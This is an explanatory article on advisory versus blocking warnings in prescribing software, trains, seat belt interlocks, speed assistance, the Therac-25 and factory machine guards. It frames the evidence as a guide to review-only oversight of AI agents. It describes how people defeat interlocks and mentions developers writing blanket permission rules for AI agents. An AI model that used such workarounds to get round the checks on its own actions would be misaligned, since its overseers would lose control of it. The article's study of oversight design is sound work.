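# How people respond to advisory and blocking warnings, and what this means for oversight that can review but not stop

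## Kinds of warning and how responses to them are measured

A warning signals a hazard early enough for someone to avoid it. Bottle labels, railway signals and messages on a doctor's or programmer's screen are all warnings, but they differ in how much choice they leave the person who receives them. An advisory warning lets the action proceed whether or not anyone responds. A blocking warning holds the action until someone releases it, or prevents it entirely.

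People often go ahead despite warnings, and researchers in ergonomics, medicine and computer security have spent decades measuring how often. Their findings are now relevant to overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies are giving these agents more and more work. Some overseers, human or automated, can halt an agent's action, while those with review-only oversight can only examine it and comment. Their comments are advisory warnings, so research on advisory warnings in other fields is one guide to what such comments can achieve.

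### One drug order, four kinds of warning

Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. Some antibiotics make bleeding much more likely when taken with warfarin, and the hospital's ordering software can detect these combinations. The hospital can choose among four responses, from the mildest to the strictest.

| Kind of warning | What appears on the screen | What the order needs to go through | If the doctor does not respond |
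|---|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | A coloured icon or a line of text beside the order | Nothing | The order goes through |
| Soft stop | A window over the order form | A click, or a reason from the same doctor | The order waits |
| Near hard stop | A window with a refusal and a way round it | A deliberately inconvenient step, such as a call to the pharmacist | The order does not go through |
| Hard stop | A window with a refusal | A third party's consent; in the strictest form, nothing will release it | The order does not go through |

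Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a near hard stop for this situation, which they and their colleagues tested at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The alert window labelled the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get round the stop by telephoning the pharmacist or by entering in the window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. The second route needed no pharmacist, so it was in effect a soft stop that required a reason and accepted only one. Clinicians used this route for only seven alerts during the study.

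Two properties vary in the table: whether the warning interrupts the person, and what must happen for the action to proceed. Discussions of warnings often conflate them. The computer security researcher Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, places warnings on a single scale from passive to active. At the active end she puts the Firefox browser's response to a suspected phishing site (a fake site built to steal passwords), where the page does not load unless the user clicks a link to override the block. But she also counts as active a sound or an animation that draws attention without stopping the task. An action can also be blocked without a warning. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a review, lists three studies in which hospitals removed the option to order a certain test, so doctors there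 could not order it at all and might never see a warning.

The medical literature does not use the labels "hard stop" and "soft stop" consistently. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, count a block as a hard stop even if a call to a pharmacist can lift it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, and "soft stop" for one that the prescriber can close without deciding anything. The economic review found "hard-stop" used for both a click-through window and a true restriction. An override counted in a published figure for hard stops may therefore have taken only a single click, so the only safe way to compare two figures is to check what released the order in each case.

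The last column of the table matters most for oversight. If a person does not respond to an advisory warning, the action proceeds, so inattention lets hazards through. An approval prompt holds an automated system's next action until a person says yes or no, so inattention stalls the work, which gives the person a reason to say yes quickly. Designers can also choose a third default, in which the system escalates if nobody answers. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that watches over older adults and starts a safety check when it detects a possible emergency. If the person does not answer within 60 seconds, the robot goes into emergency mode. This default can cause false alarms, since someone who is asleep may not hear the check.

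### From signal to action

An advisory warning can work only through the person who receives it. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his collaborators describe this process as a series of steps in the communication-human information processing model. In the version presented in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a message travels from a source through a channel, such as print or sound, to a receiver. The receiver must then notice the message, understand it, believe it and be motivated to act on it before any behaviour follows.

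The doctor with the warfarin patient first has to notice the alert. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, divide this step in two. Her attention must switch to the warning and then stay there long enough for her to take it in. Size, contrast, colour, borders and position help draw her attention. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning placed on the file cabinet used in their task. Repetition makes both parts harder, because people attend less to a signal that keeps returning without consequence, which psychologists call habituation.

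Next she has to understand the message. Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning include four components: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding it. An alert with only the words "drug interaction" names the hazard but omits the consequence, bleeding, and the instruction to use an alternative antibiotic. The instruction matters because, as Cranor points out, a person can understand that a danger exists without knowing how to avoid it.

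The doctor then has to believe the alert. Whether she does depends on the credibility of the source and on her past experience. If she has prescribed the pair before without trouble, she may doubt that this patient is at risk. Cranor expects experts to follow complicated instructions better than novices do, but also to second-guess warnings more, sometimes wrongly. Even a doctor who believes the alert needs a motive to act on it, some sense that avoiding the hazard is worth the trouble of finding another drug. Stating the consequences explicitly seems to help, as Wogalter and colleagues cite studies that link it to stronger intentions to be careful and to more use of protective equipment.

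Small losses at each step of such a chain add up. If nine in ten people got through each of the five steps (notice, understand, believe, find a motive, act), and the losses were independent, only 59% would act. This figure illustrates the mechanism but isn't a prediction, because people skip and repeat steps, as Cranor acknowledges in her adaptation of the model for computer security.

The four kinds of warning also differ in which steps they depend on. A passive alert works only if the person completes all five. An interruptive alert, which halts the task until the person responds, ensures little more than the switch of attention, because the doctor can close the window without reading it. A hard stop prevents the action even if she has not noticed, understood or believed the warning. Passive alerts should therefore be the weakest, but the evidence on them is limited. *The Effect of Computerized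 Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found positive results in every study of passive alerts it covered, but none of those studies was a randomised trial.

### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

Wogalter's model begins when a warning appears, but most of the time there is no warning, and people respond to that too. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer therefore distinguishes compliance, which is how a person responds when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how they respond when it stays silent. An experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) first suggested that the two responses might be distinct.

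Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe a compliant operator as one who turns quickly from the current activity to the alarm and begins to respond. A reliant operator attends to other tasks and trusts the system to signal any problem. Different factors affect compliance and reliance, and the two are somewhat independent, so one person can be low on compliance and high on reliance. For example, a doctor who dismisses every interaction alert may also have stopped checking for interactions herself because the software does it. Her override rate would reflect her low compliance but not her high reliance.

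Evidence on whether false alarms reduce compliance is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which participants complied less when there were more false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the cues at both high and low reliability.

Measuring compliance also requires a baseline, since some people would have done the safe thing anyway. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* states the condition formally. Let A be the required action, N the condition that it is necessary, and S the presence of a warning system. Compliance then means

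P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and not S).

If the inequality runs the other way, the warning system has made the required action less likely, and the term for that is reactance.

The Pennsylvania trial shows how much the baseline can matter. Strom and Schinnar counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. In the alert group, 57% of responses were as desired, compared with 13.5% in the control group, where pharmacists telephoned clinicians about the risk instead. Only the difference can be attributed to the alert, and it reflects a comparison with a phone call rather than with no warning.

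### Override rate and positive predictive value

The most common measure of response is the override rate, the share of warnings after which the person goes ahead without changing anything. Browser researchers call it the clickthrough rate. A second measure, the detector's positive predictive value, is the share of its warnings that point to a real danger. The override rate means little without this second measure.

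Suppose doctors in a hospital enter 10,000 drug orders, and 1% of them (100) are dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are real, a positive predictive value of about 15%. The detector is respectable, and most of its alerts are false only because dangerous orders are so rare. The better of the two detectors in Douer and Meyer's first experiment caught 87% of defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of intact ones. Its positive predictive value was 82% because 40% of the items were defective. If only 1% had been defective, that value would have been about 6%.

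A doctor with perfect judgment who handled all 585 alerts would cancel the 90 dangerous orders and override the other 495 alerts, for an override rate of 85% with no mistakes. A doctor who picked 90 alerts at random to heed and overrode the rest would have the same override rate, but on average would stop 14 dangerous orders, let 76 through and cancel 76 safe ones.

Few doctors judge perfectly, and for a doctor with no information beyond the alert, the right response depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. There are 99 safe orders for every dangerous one overall, but only 5.5 among flagged orders (495 safe and 90 dangerous). If a dangerous order does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless cancellation, that doctor should cancel every flagged order, even though 85% of them are safe. If it does less, the doctor should override every alert. Among unflagged orders, there are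 about 940 safe ones for every dangerous one, so relying on this detector's silence is far safer per order than complying with its alerts, although the detector still misses ten dangerous orders.

Hospital studies seldom report enough to distinguish a doctor who considered an alert and disagreed with it from one who never saw it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians. Ten reported override rates, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate, although earlier studies had explored that question. Ray and colleagues also allowed overrides to include non-response, so both doctors would be counted as overriding a passive alert.

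Acceptance is no more reliable as a measure. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts, most commonly because they meant to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient before deciding. When they accepted the prescription order that an alert proposed, they went on to sign it only about a third of the time.

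Under a true hard stop, the override rate falls to zero and compliance reaches 100% because the software blocks every flagged order, whatever doctors think of the alerts. It blocks all 585, including the 495 safe ones. To learn how people respond to a hard stop, researchers have to count other things, such as delays to needed treatment and orders that doctors placed by another route.

Douer and Meyer quantify this as a person's causal responsibility, H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the person's action, Y is the system's classification and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is 1 if the action is independent of the classification, as it is for a doctor who ignores the alerts, and 0 if the classification determines the action. Under a hard stop, every flagged order ends the same way, so flagged orders add nothing to the numerator. Any responsibility the doctor retains comes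 from the 9,415 orders that raised no alert.

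## Signals and interlocks on trains, cars and machines, from the 1950s

Engineers had to choose between warning people and stopping them long before doctors ordered drugs by computer. Their standard advice is to remove the hazard if possible, guard against whatever hazard remains, and rely on a warning only where neither will do. For example, a saw that cannot start while its cover is open protects a worker who is too distracted to heed a warning sticker.

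Donald Norman, a psychologist who writes about design, uses the term "forcing function" for a constraint that prevents a person from taking the next step until they have completed the one before. One example is an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running unless a safety condition is met, such as a microwave oven's door being closed. The engineers' ranking assumes that such devices stay in place, but people often disable them.

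### Trains that warn and trains that brake

In the 1950s British Railways began to install the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which alerts drivers as they approach a signal. A bell sounds if the line is clear, and a horn sounds if the signal is at caution or red. After the horn, the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. A driver who presses it can carry on, even past a red signal.

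AWS is therefore a soft stop. Its default is safe, since the train brakes if a driver has fallen asleep and does not press the button. But the same horn sounds for caution and for red. On a busy line a driver may cancel it many times a day at caution signals, where carrying on at a lower speed is correct. Pressing the button shows that the driver responded to the horn, but not that the driver saw the signal's colour.

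Two crashes in west London exposed both weaknesses of the Automatic Warning System (AWS). At Southall in 1997, an express whose AWS was out of use passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. At Ladbroke Grove in 1999, the AWS was working, but the driver of a commuter train cancelled the warning and passed a red signal into the path of an express, and 31 people died.

British Rail had by then developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes without waiting for the driver. One sensor, on the approach to a red signal, checks whether the train is going too fast to stop. Another, at the signal, triggers the brakes of any train that passes it at red. By 2003 the equipment was on all trains and at more than 12,000 signals, according to *The Train Protection and Warning System*, an account of the rollout. In March of that year, a minister told a member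 of parliament that no driver had passed a red signal after cancelling TPWS, because drivers cannot switch it off (Hansard, 2003).

The minister also reported that the most serious cases of signals passed at danger (SPADs) had fallen by 70% in 18 months. *Signals passed at danger*, a page from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), says the risk from SPADs fell by around 80% between March 2001 and September 2006. This measure weights each incident by the harm it did or could have done, so it reflects the benefit of TPWS, which often stops a train just beyond a red signal and so prevents the collision but not the SPAD.

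Neither figure isolates the effect of automatic braking. The minister said that TPWS did not account for all of the 70%. During the longer period the railways also withdrew an old type of carriage and learned more about why drivers miss signals. No comparison group exists, because the whole network received the system at about the same time. Still, one would expect a fall of this size from a device that brakes the train when the driver fails to.

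After TPWS has stopped a train, the driver can still reset the system and carry on without first speaking to the signaller, perhaps believing that the equipment braked by mistake. The industry calls this "reset and continue". The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body formed in response to the Ladbroke Grove crash, has modelled the risk for every operator and fleet. The model, described in RSSB's *Retrofitting In-Cab TPWS*, estimates how far new cab equipment would reduce that risk. RSSB first completed the model in 2008 and updated it in 2011, 2015 and 2018.

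The decline in risk from SPADs has levelled off over the last 10 to 15 years, according to RSSB's *Signals passed at danger*, and SPADs still make up about 30% of train accident risk, according to RSSB's *SPAD Risk Subgroup*. The ORR believes that the industry is "at the limit of human reliability" and that a further large reduction will have to come from better train protection. The planned successor, the European Train Control System, supervises a train's speed, but completing it will take decades. The industry's *Train Protection Strategy* therefore proposes improving TPWS in the meantime, including its limited protection against speeding.

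### The seat belt interlock of 1974

In the United States, a block reached millions of car owners at once. Unlike train drivers, they were not trained professionals working under supervision.

Few Americans wore seat belts around 1970. From January 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, let carmakers choose between installing automatic protection, such as airbags, and installing a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers soon learned to silence it permanently by tying a knot in the belt or by leaving it buckled and tucked behind the seat, as the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts.

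The interlock prevented both tricks. In almost all cars built after August 15, 1973, the people in front had to sit down and then pull out or buckle their belts each time before the engine would start. The board found only one government-funded study of the device from before the rule, and it used rental cars. Two later surveys observed belt use in ordinary traffic, one at 138 sites in six urban areas and the other in 19 cities. The table gives the share wearing any belt.

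| Study | Little or no reminder | Light and buzzer | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, before the rule | 23% | 49% and 51% (two versions) | 56% |
| Six urban areas | 23% | 25% and 28% (1972 and 1973 models) | 59% |
| 19 cities, late 1974 | 16% | 28% | 51% |

In traffic, the interlock roughly doubled belt use compared with the buzzer. In the rental cars it made no significant difference, since the buzzers worked nearly as well. The board attributes this to people being less likely to disable a device in a rental car than in their own. If so, the buzzer was weak in private cars more because owners could easily silence it than because it was advisory.

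*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports nearly 30,000 observations of 1974 cars from the 19-city survey. The share of drivers and front passengers in these cars who wore both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% in November. In 1973 cars, the share stayed between 3% and 6%, but comparing the two overstates the interlock's effect because the 1974 cars also had a new belt that joined the two straps. The table's comparison of the use of any belt, 51% against 28%, is fairer.

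Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline. A third said someone had defeated their interlock, most often by unplugging the sensor that detected a person in the seat. Another 13% got round it while leaving it connected, for example by buckling the belt behind their back or starting the engine without sitting down. Drivers complained that belts were uncomfortable, inconvenient or unnecessary on short trips. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable.

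The device also caused problems for people who complied. About one driver in five reported a malfunction, most often a car that would not start even with the belts fastened, and about half of these drivers had not had it fixed. The same error rate does much more harm in a blocking system than in an advisory one, because a faulty interlock strands a driver whom a faulty buzzer would only annoy.

*Safety Sells*, a history from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, reports that two months after the rule took effect, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98% were hostile. When Congress debated the device in August 1974, members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke of individual liberty. The House voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement, and the Senate backed a similar motion by 64 to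 21.

President Ford signed the ban that October. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) shows that the law also barred NHTSA from requiring or accepting a belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. The law prohibited garages from removing federally required safety equipment, but made an exception for interlocks and belt buzzers.

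The eight-second reminder that followed had almost no effect. A federal study at Phoenix airport found that 13.1% of renters wore both belts in cars with the reminder, compared with 12.8% in cars without one. The backlash against the interlock had therefore also eliminated an advisory warning that might have worked. The interlock didn't create a lasting habit for most people either. A survey a few years later, reported in Automotive Fleet, found that 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, which was more than the 21.1% in 1976 models but far below the early figures.

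### Persistent reminders against interlocks

Belt use in the United States rose to about 90% over the following decades, largely through state laws and police enforcement. In 2012 Congress relaxed its restrictions, so NHTSA could again require longer reminders and accept an interlock as one way of meeting a safety standard. That reopened the comparison between blocking and warning, this time for the minority who still sometimes drove unbelted.

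David Kidd and colleagues at IIHS first tested a gearshift interlock, which prevented unbelted drivers from putting the car into gear. Drivers who had the interlock in their second week wore belts for 89% of their travel, up from 85% in the first week. Belt use in the comparison group, which kept an ordinary reminder, fell from 77% to 69%. Six of the 16 people with the interlock sometimes bypassed it, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

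A second trial, reported in Kidd and Singer (2019), *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, recruited 49 people who had recently been ticketed for driving unbelted and who admitted that they did not always buckle up. Each person drove two cars for a week each. The researchers combined these data with those from the earlier trial and compared every device with a weak reminder of three seven-second chimes.

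| Device | Change in belt use relative to the weak reminder |
|---|---|
| Reminder lasting at least 90 seconds | +30% |
| Reminder that never stops | +34% |
| Interlock limiting speed to 15 mph | +33% |
| Gearshift interlock | +16% (not statistically significant) |

The persistent reminders did as well as the better interlock. The new trial had only 16 or 17 people in each group, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign that blocking worked better. In IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), Kidd explains the result by dividing unbelted drivers into two groups. Many forget, and a long reminder is enough for them. Others dislike the belt so much that they buckle it behind them or sit on it, which gets around an interlock too. A block can improve on a reminder only among people who would ignore the reminder, and they have the strongest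 motive to defeat the block.

More participants circumvented the speed-limiting interlock than the reminders. The interlock could also slow the car in error, which a chime cannot do. Two participants said the car had slowed suddenly because it registered groceries or other objects as an unbelted passenger, and another two felt that a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash.

It is less clear whether people would accept interlocks today. In a survey after the road trial, participants rated interlocks less acceptable than reminders. But when some participants returned to try six systems on short drives, they found interlocks no less acceptable than reminders. The first result probably deserves more weight, because drivers experience more of a device's nuisance during a week of errands than in a short demonstration.

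US policy on seat belts has moved towards stronger advisory warnings. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) strengthened the reminder for the front seats and required one for the rear. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) postponed compliance to September 2028, after carmakers said they needed more time to redesign and test their systems. Many manufacturers have strengthened their reminders before the law requires it. Nearly 70% of the 2025 models that IIHS tested earned its top rating, which requires an audible reminder of at least 90 seconds, according to Motor1's *This Startling Statistic Is Why Seatbelt Reminders Have Gotten So Annoying*.

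### Speed assistance and the off switch

Intelligent speed assistance, a more recent attempt to influence drivers, comes in three forms. An advisory version displays the limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. An overridable version also slows the car, but the driver can override it. A mandatory version prevents the driver from exceeding the limit.

The European Union has required speed assistance on all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can overrule it. RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, a comment from a British motoring organisation, says the overridable version sounds a warning and then slows the car down. The driver can override it by pushing hard on the accelerator, for instance to get clear of a hazard. Drivers can also switch the assistance off, which removes the warning along with the braking.

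The British consumer group Which? surveyed more than 1,500 drivers and found that 54% turned off at least one of five driver aids at least some of the time, as GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* reported. Speed assistance was turned off most often. Nearly half of its users did so at least sometimes, and most of those who did felt they didn't need it. By contrast, half of the people who turned off lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car, found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

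Professional drivers behave similarly. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers. In it, 59% said they did not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five said they switched them off frequently. Drivers switched off lane keeping most often, followed by speed assistance. These are self-reports, and the 59% could include both a driver who turns the system off on one badly marked road and a driver who turns it off every morning. The surveys show that disabling is common, but they cannot show how much protection is lost.

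Errors may be part of the reason. Speed assistance reads signs with a camera, often checking them against a map, and can pick up a sign meant for a parallel road. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* (Awan, 2026) describes road tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, that point to a gap in how regulators approve these systems. Official tests focus on accuracy over the distance driven, whereas Thatcham examined the places where the limit changes.

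Measuring accuracy by distance can make a system look more reliable than it seems to drivers. Suppose a car travels 50 kilometres, passes ten changes of speed limit, and shows the wrong limit for 200 metres after each. The display is wrong for two kilometres, so it is 96% accurate by distance, but it is wrong at every change, when the driver is most likely to look at it. Thatcham warns that repeated inaccuracies could lead drivers to switch the system off.

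Some US states are moving towards speed limiters that certain drivers cannot ignore. Popular Science reported that Virginia was the first to pass such a law, which lets judges order people convicted of reckless driving to install an active speed limiter. Unlike ordinary buyers, these drivers have a reason to tolerate the limiter, because the alternative may be prison or losing the right to drive.

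### The Therac-25 and the "P" key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). It had no hardware interlocks to catch a software fault (Hackaday, *Killed by a Machine*, 2015), while its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits. A bug in the software of both machines blew fuses on the Therac-20 but injured patients on the Therac-25.

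When the Therac-25's software detected a problem, it either suspended or paused treatment. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset before the machine would run again. A "treatment pause" kept all the settings, and the operator could resume by pressing one key, "P" for proceed. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset, according to *The Operator Interface*, an account of the console. In the terms used for hospital alerts, the pause was a soft stop and the suspend was closer to a near hard stop.

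The software therefore determined how much effort the operator had to spend after a fault, and it often required little for a dangerous one. Some messages showed only the word "malfunction" and a number, with no explanation on the screen. Pauses were also routine, up to 40 in a day, and almost all were harmless. Operators learned that a pause usually meant the patient had received too little radiation, and that the remedy was to press "P".

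In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five seconds into a patient's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" to resume, and did so each time the machine paused with the same display, until the fifth pause suspended the treatment. The patient later complained of burning. A technician for the manufacturer estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is around 200.

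Pressing "P" was not careless, because the display indicated that no radiation had reached the patient and pressing the key had been the right response every time before. The warning had a low positive predictive value, and the operator could not tell a dangerous pause from a harmless one at the console. Even a more cautious operator would not have prevented every injury, because the machine paused only after the beam had fired. Refusing to press "P" could have limited the dose, but only an independent interlock could have stopped the first burst.

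The manufacturer's eventual corrections reflect both points. Under the plan Leveson and Turner describe, any dose-related interruption would suspend treatment instead of pausing it, so operators would have to re-enter all the settings before restarting. The plan also added a hardware shutdown independent of the software and replaced the cryptic messages with meaningful ones.

### Guards on factory machines

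Industrial machines had physical guards long before computers had alerts. A typical guard is a door with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens it. In a German study, around 1,000 safety experts estimated that workers defeat such devices, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV, the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

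The 37% figure is uncertain because it rests on experts' estimates rather than inspections. Accounts of the study also disagree about whether it refers to machines or protective devices, and whether it covers all of industry or only metalworking. Even so, a figure in this range means that defeating guards was common in German factories, not limited to a few reckless workers.

People tampered with guards to simplify or speed up their work, and because many machines gave them no safe way to do some of it. *Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, a German body that represents safety interests in standard-setting, traces much of the tampering to setting up, adjusting and troubleshooting. A worker may need to run a machine with its door open to see why a part keeps jamming, but the guard's designer had planned for production and overlooked repair. Newer machines had the same problem, so replacing old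 equipment would not have solved it.

*Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, which reports research on computer-controlled machine tools, gives similar causes: poor visibility through the guard and unusually shaped components. Operators also often thought that some machines had guards to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits rather than the people using them. The "believe" step of the warning process seems to matter for blocks as well, since a block stops people who do not believe in it only until they find a way to defeat it.

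After the 2006 study, rules began to require manufacturers and operators to reduce the incentives for tampering as well as prevent it. A follow-up survey of 839 people, conducted between late 2019 and 2022, suggested that workers still tampered with more than a quarter of machines. According to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), the survey linked tampering to around 10,000 injuries a year, some fatal, and found that management mostly tolerated the practice.

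The fall from 37% to about a quarter may reflect the new duties, but the two surveys are hard to compare. According to DGUV, the second recruited respondents at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and through social media, so they may have differed from those of 2006. The finding about management is perhaps more informative. A worker who bridges a switch alone takes a risk with the employer, but if supervisors know and say nothing, management has in effect decided that the guard reduces output too much.

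### When a block gets in the way of ordinary work

People disable a block instead of putting up with it because a workaround can soon save more time than it takes to set up. If a guard adds 30 seconds each time a worker clears a jam, and bridging its switch takes five minutes, the worker makes up that time after ten jams, possibly on the first morning. The worker may go a whole career without seeing the guard prevent an injury.

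The belt interlock fared badly by this measure because drivers had to buckle up at every start, even to move the car a few metres. They could disable it permanently by pulling one plug. By contrast, a train driver who approaches signals at the right speed hardly ever triggers automatic braking, so there is little to gain from defeating it, and the design gives the driver no switch to turn it off. This comparison doesn't show whether intervening rarely or being hard to disable matters more, since the train system has both features and the belt interlock had neither.

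Some people disable safety systems for reasons other than obstruction. Many drivers disliked the seat belt itself, and many who turn off speed assistance think they don't need it. But when a block interrupts legitimate tasks, even people who accept its purpose look for a way round it. Hospital staff have done this with prescribing blocks, and software developers do it when they write blanket permission rules for AI agents. These workarounds are often worse than a single override, because they also remove the protection on later occasions when the danger is real.

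Designers can lower the incentive to bypass an interlock by providing an approved way to do the task it blocks. A machine tool, for example, could have a setup mode that lets it run with the door open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a button. The worker can then watch the part that keeps jamming, and the interlock is still connected when production restarts.

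## Prescribing alerts in hospitals, 2000 to 2010

In the 1990s and 2000s, many hospitals replaced handwritten prescriptions with computerised physician order entry, software in which doctors enter their own orders. The software eliminates illegible handwriting and can compare each order with the patient's record before anyone gives the drug. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, cites an American study in which serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 86% after four and a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the software.

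When prescribing software finds a problem, it can warn the doctor, as a seat belt buzzer warns a driver, or block the order, as the seat belt interlock kept the engine from starting. Hospitals tried both in this period. Researchers in Philadelphia tested two designs in randomised trials, a kind of evidence that is missing for train brakes.

### How the software checks an order

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the outpatient system at Partners HealthCare, a Boston network that includes two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's current medications using about 5,000 drug-interaction rules. If a rule matches, an alert appears with a recommendation, such as not prescribing the two drugs together. The system also checks for allergies, and systems elsewhere check for excessive doses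 and duplicate orders.

An alert can be wrong even when the rule behind it is right. The medication list may include a drug that the patient stopped last month, or the record may list an upset stomach as an allergy. The software can also miss a real danger, such as when a doctor types a drug's name as free text instead of selecting it. Before Dutch doctors entered their own orders, hospital pharmacies often typed them in after the patient had received the drug, so any alert came too late.

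Partners sorted drug interactions into three levels of severity. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes what the doctor saw at each level. For the most severe interactions, the button for continuing with the new order stayed inactive until the doctor agreed to discontinue the drug already on the patient's list. This was a hard stop on the combination, because the doctor could order either drug but not both. One such combination is sildenafil (Viagra) and nitrates, a group of heart drugs, which together can make blood pressure fall sharply.

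Moderate interactions triggered a soft stop, which let the doctor keep both drugs by choosing a reason from a list or typing one. The mildest interactions triggered a passive alert, a line of text shown where the prescribing screen had room.

Partners used hard stops sparingly. Over one year in 31 clinics, the software issued 16,603 interaction alerts, of which 73 were hard stops, 3,770 were soft stops and 12,760 were passive.

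Some alerts of the time were much cruder. A screenshot from AHRQ (2007), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, shows an alert that reads "Warning: Major Drug interaction, press ok to continue prescribing". The alert omits the consequence of the interaction and offers no alternative drug, and its only instruction is how to get past the warning.

### How often doctors overrode alerts

Heleen van der Sijs led the ordering system project at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, where doctors complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. In a 2006 review of research published up to the end of 2004, she and three colleagues found 17 relevant papers. In the nine that gave figures, doctors had overridden between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

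| Setting | Orders | Orders with an alert | Alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital, Birmingham | 87,789 | 20% | 90% |
| Teaching hospital, Seattle | 42,641 | 11% | 78% |
| Teaching hospital, New York (doses for kidney patients) | 4,596 | 11% | 68% |
| Teaching hospital, Amsterdam | 150,358 | 36% | 90% |
| Primary care, Boston | 24,034 | 14% | 94% |
| Primary care, Montreal | 6,260 | 30% | 55% |

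In these studies, override rates were not higher at sites with more frequent alerts. Doctors in Montreal saw alerts on twice as large a share of orders as doctors in Boston, but overrode far fewer of them. However, six sites with different software are too few to rule out a relationship. At one Boston hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to about 75% over five years.

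Override rates for some types of alert fell outside the range of 49% to 96%. In Birmingham, doctors overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. In Montreal, they overrode 90% of dose alerts but only 35% of interaction alerts, although that system counted some interactions as toxicity alerts, which had an override rate of 84%. Being able to lower a dose and still give the drug therefore doesn't seem to explain the low rate in Birmingham. The quality of the rules behind an alert probably matters more than its type.

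Override rates did not fall much in later years. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) found that 88% were overridden at another hospital, even though it counted only alerts classed as very severe.

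### Reasons for overriding, and the harm that followed

Doctors most often cited alert fatigue, the decline in response as warnings accumulate, as their reason for overriding alerts. They described alerts that were trivial, irrelevant to the patient or repeated. Others said the patient needed the drug, they trusted their own knowledge, or they had no time. Some found the text too long and the consequences unclear. In a British survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them.

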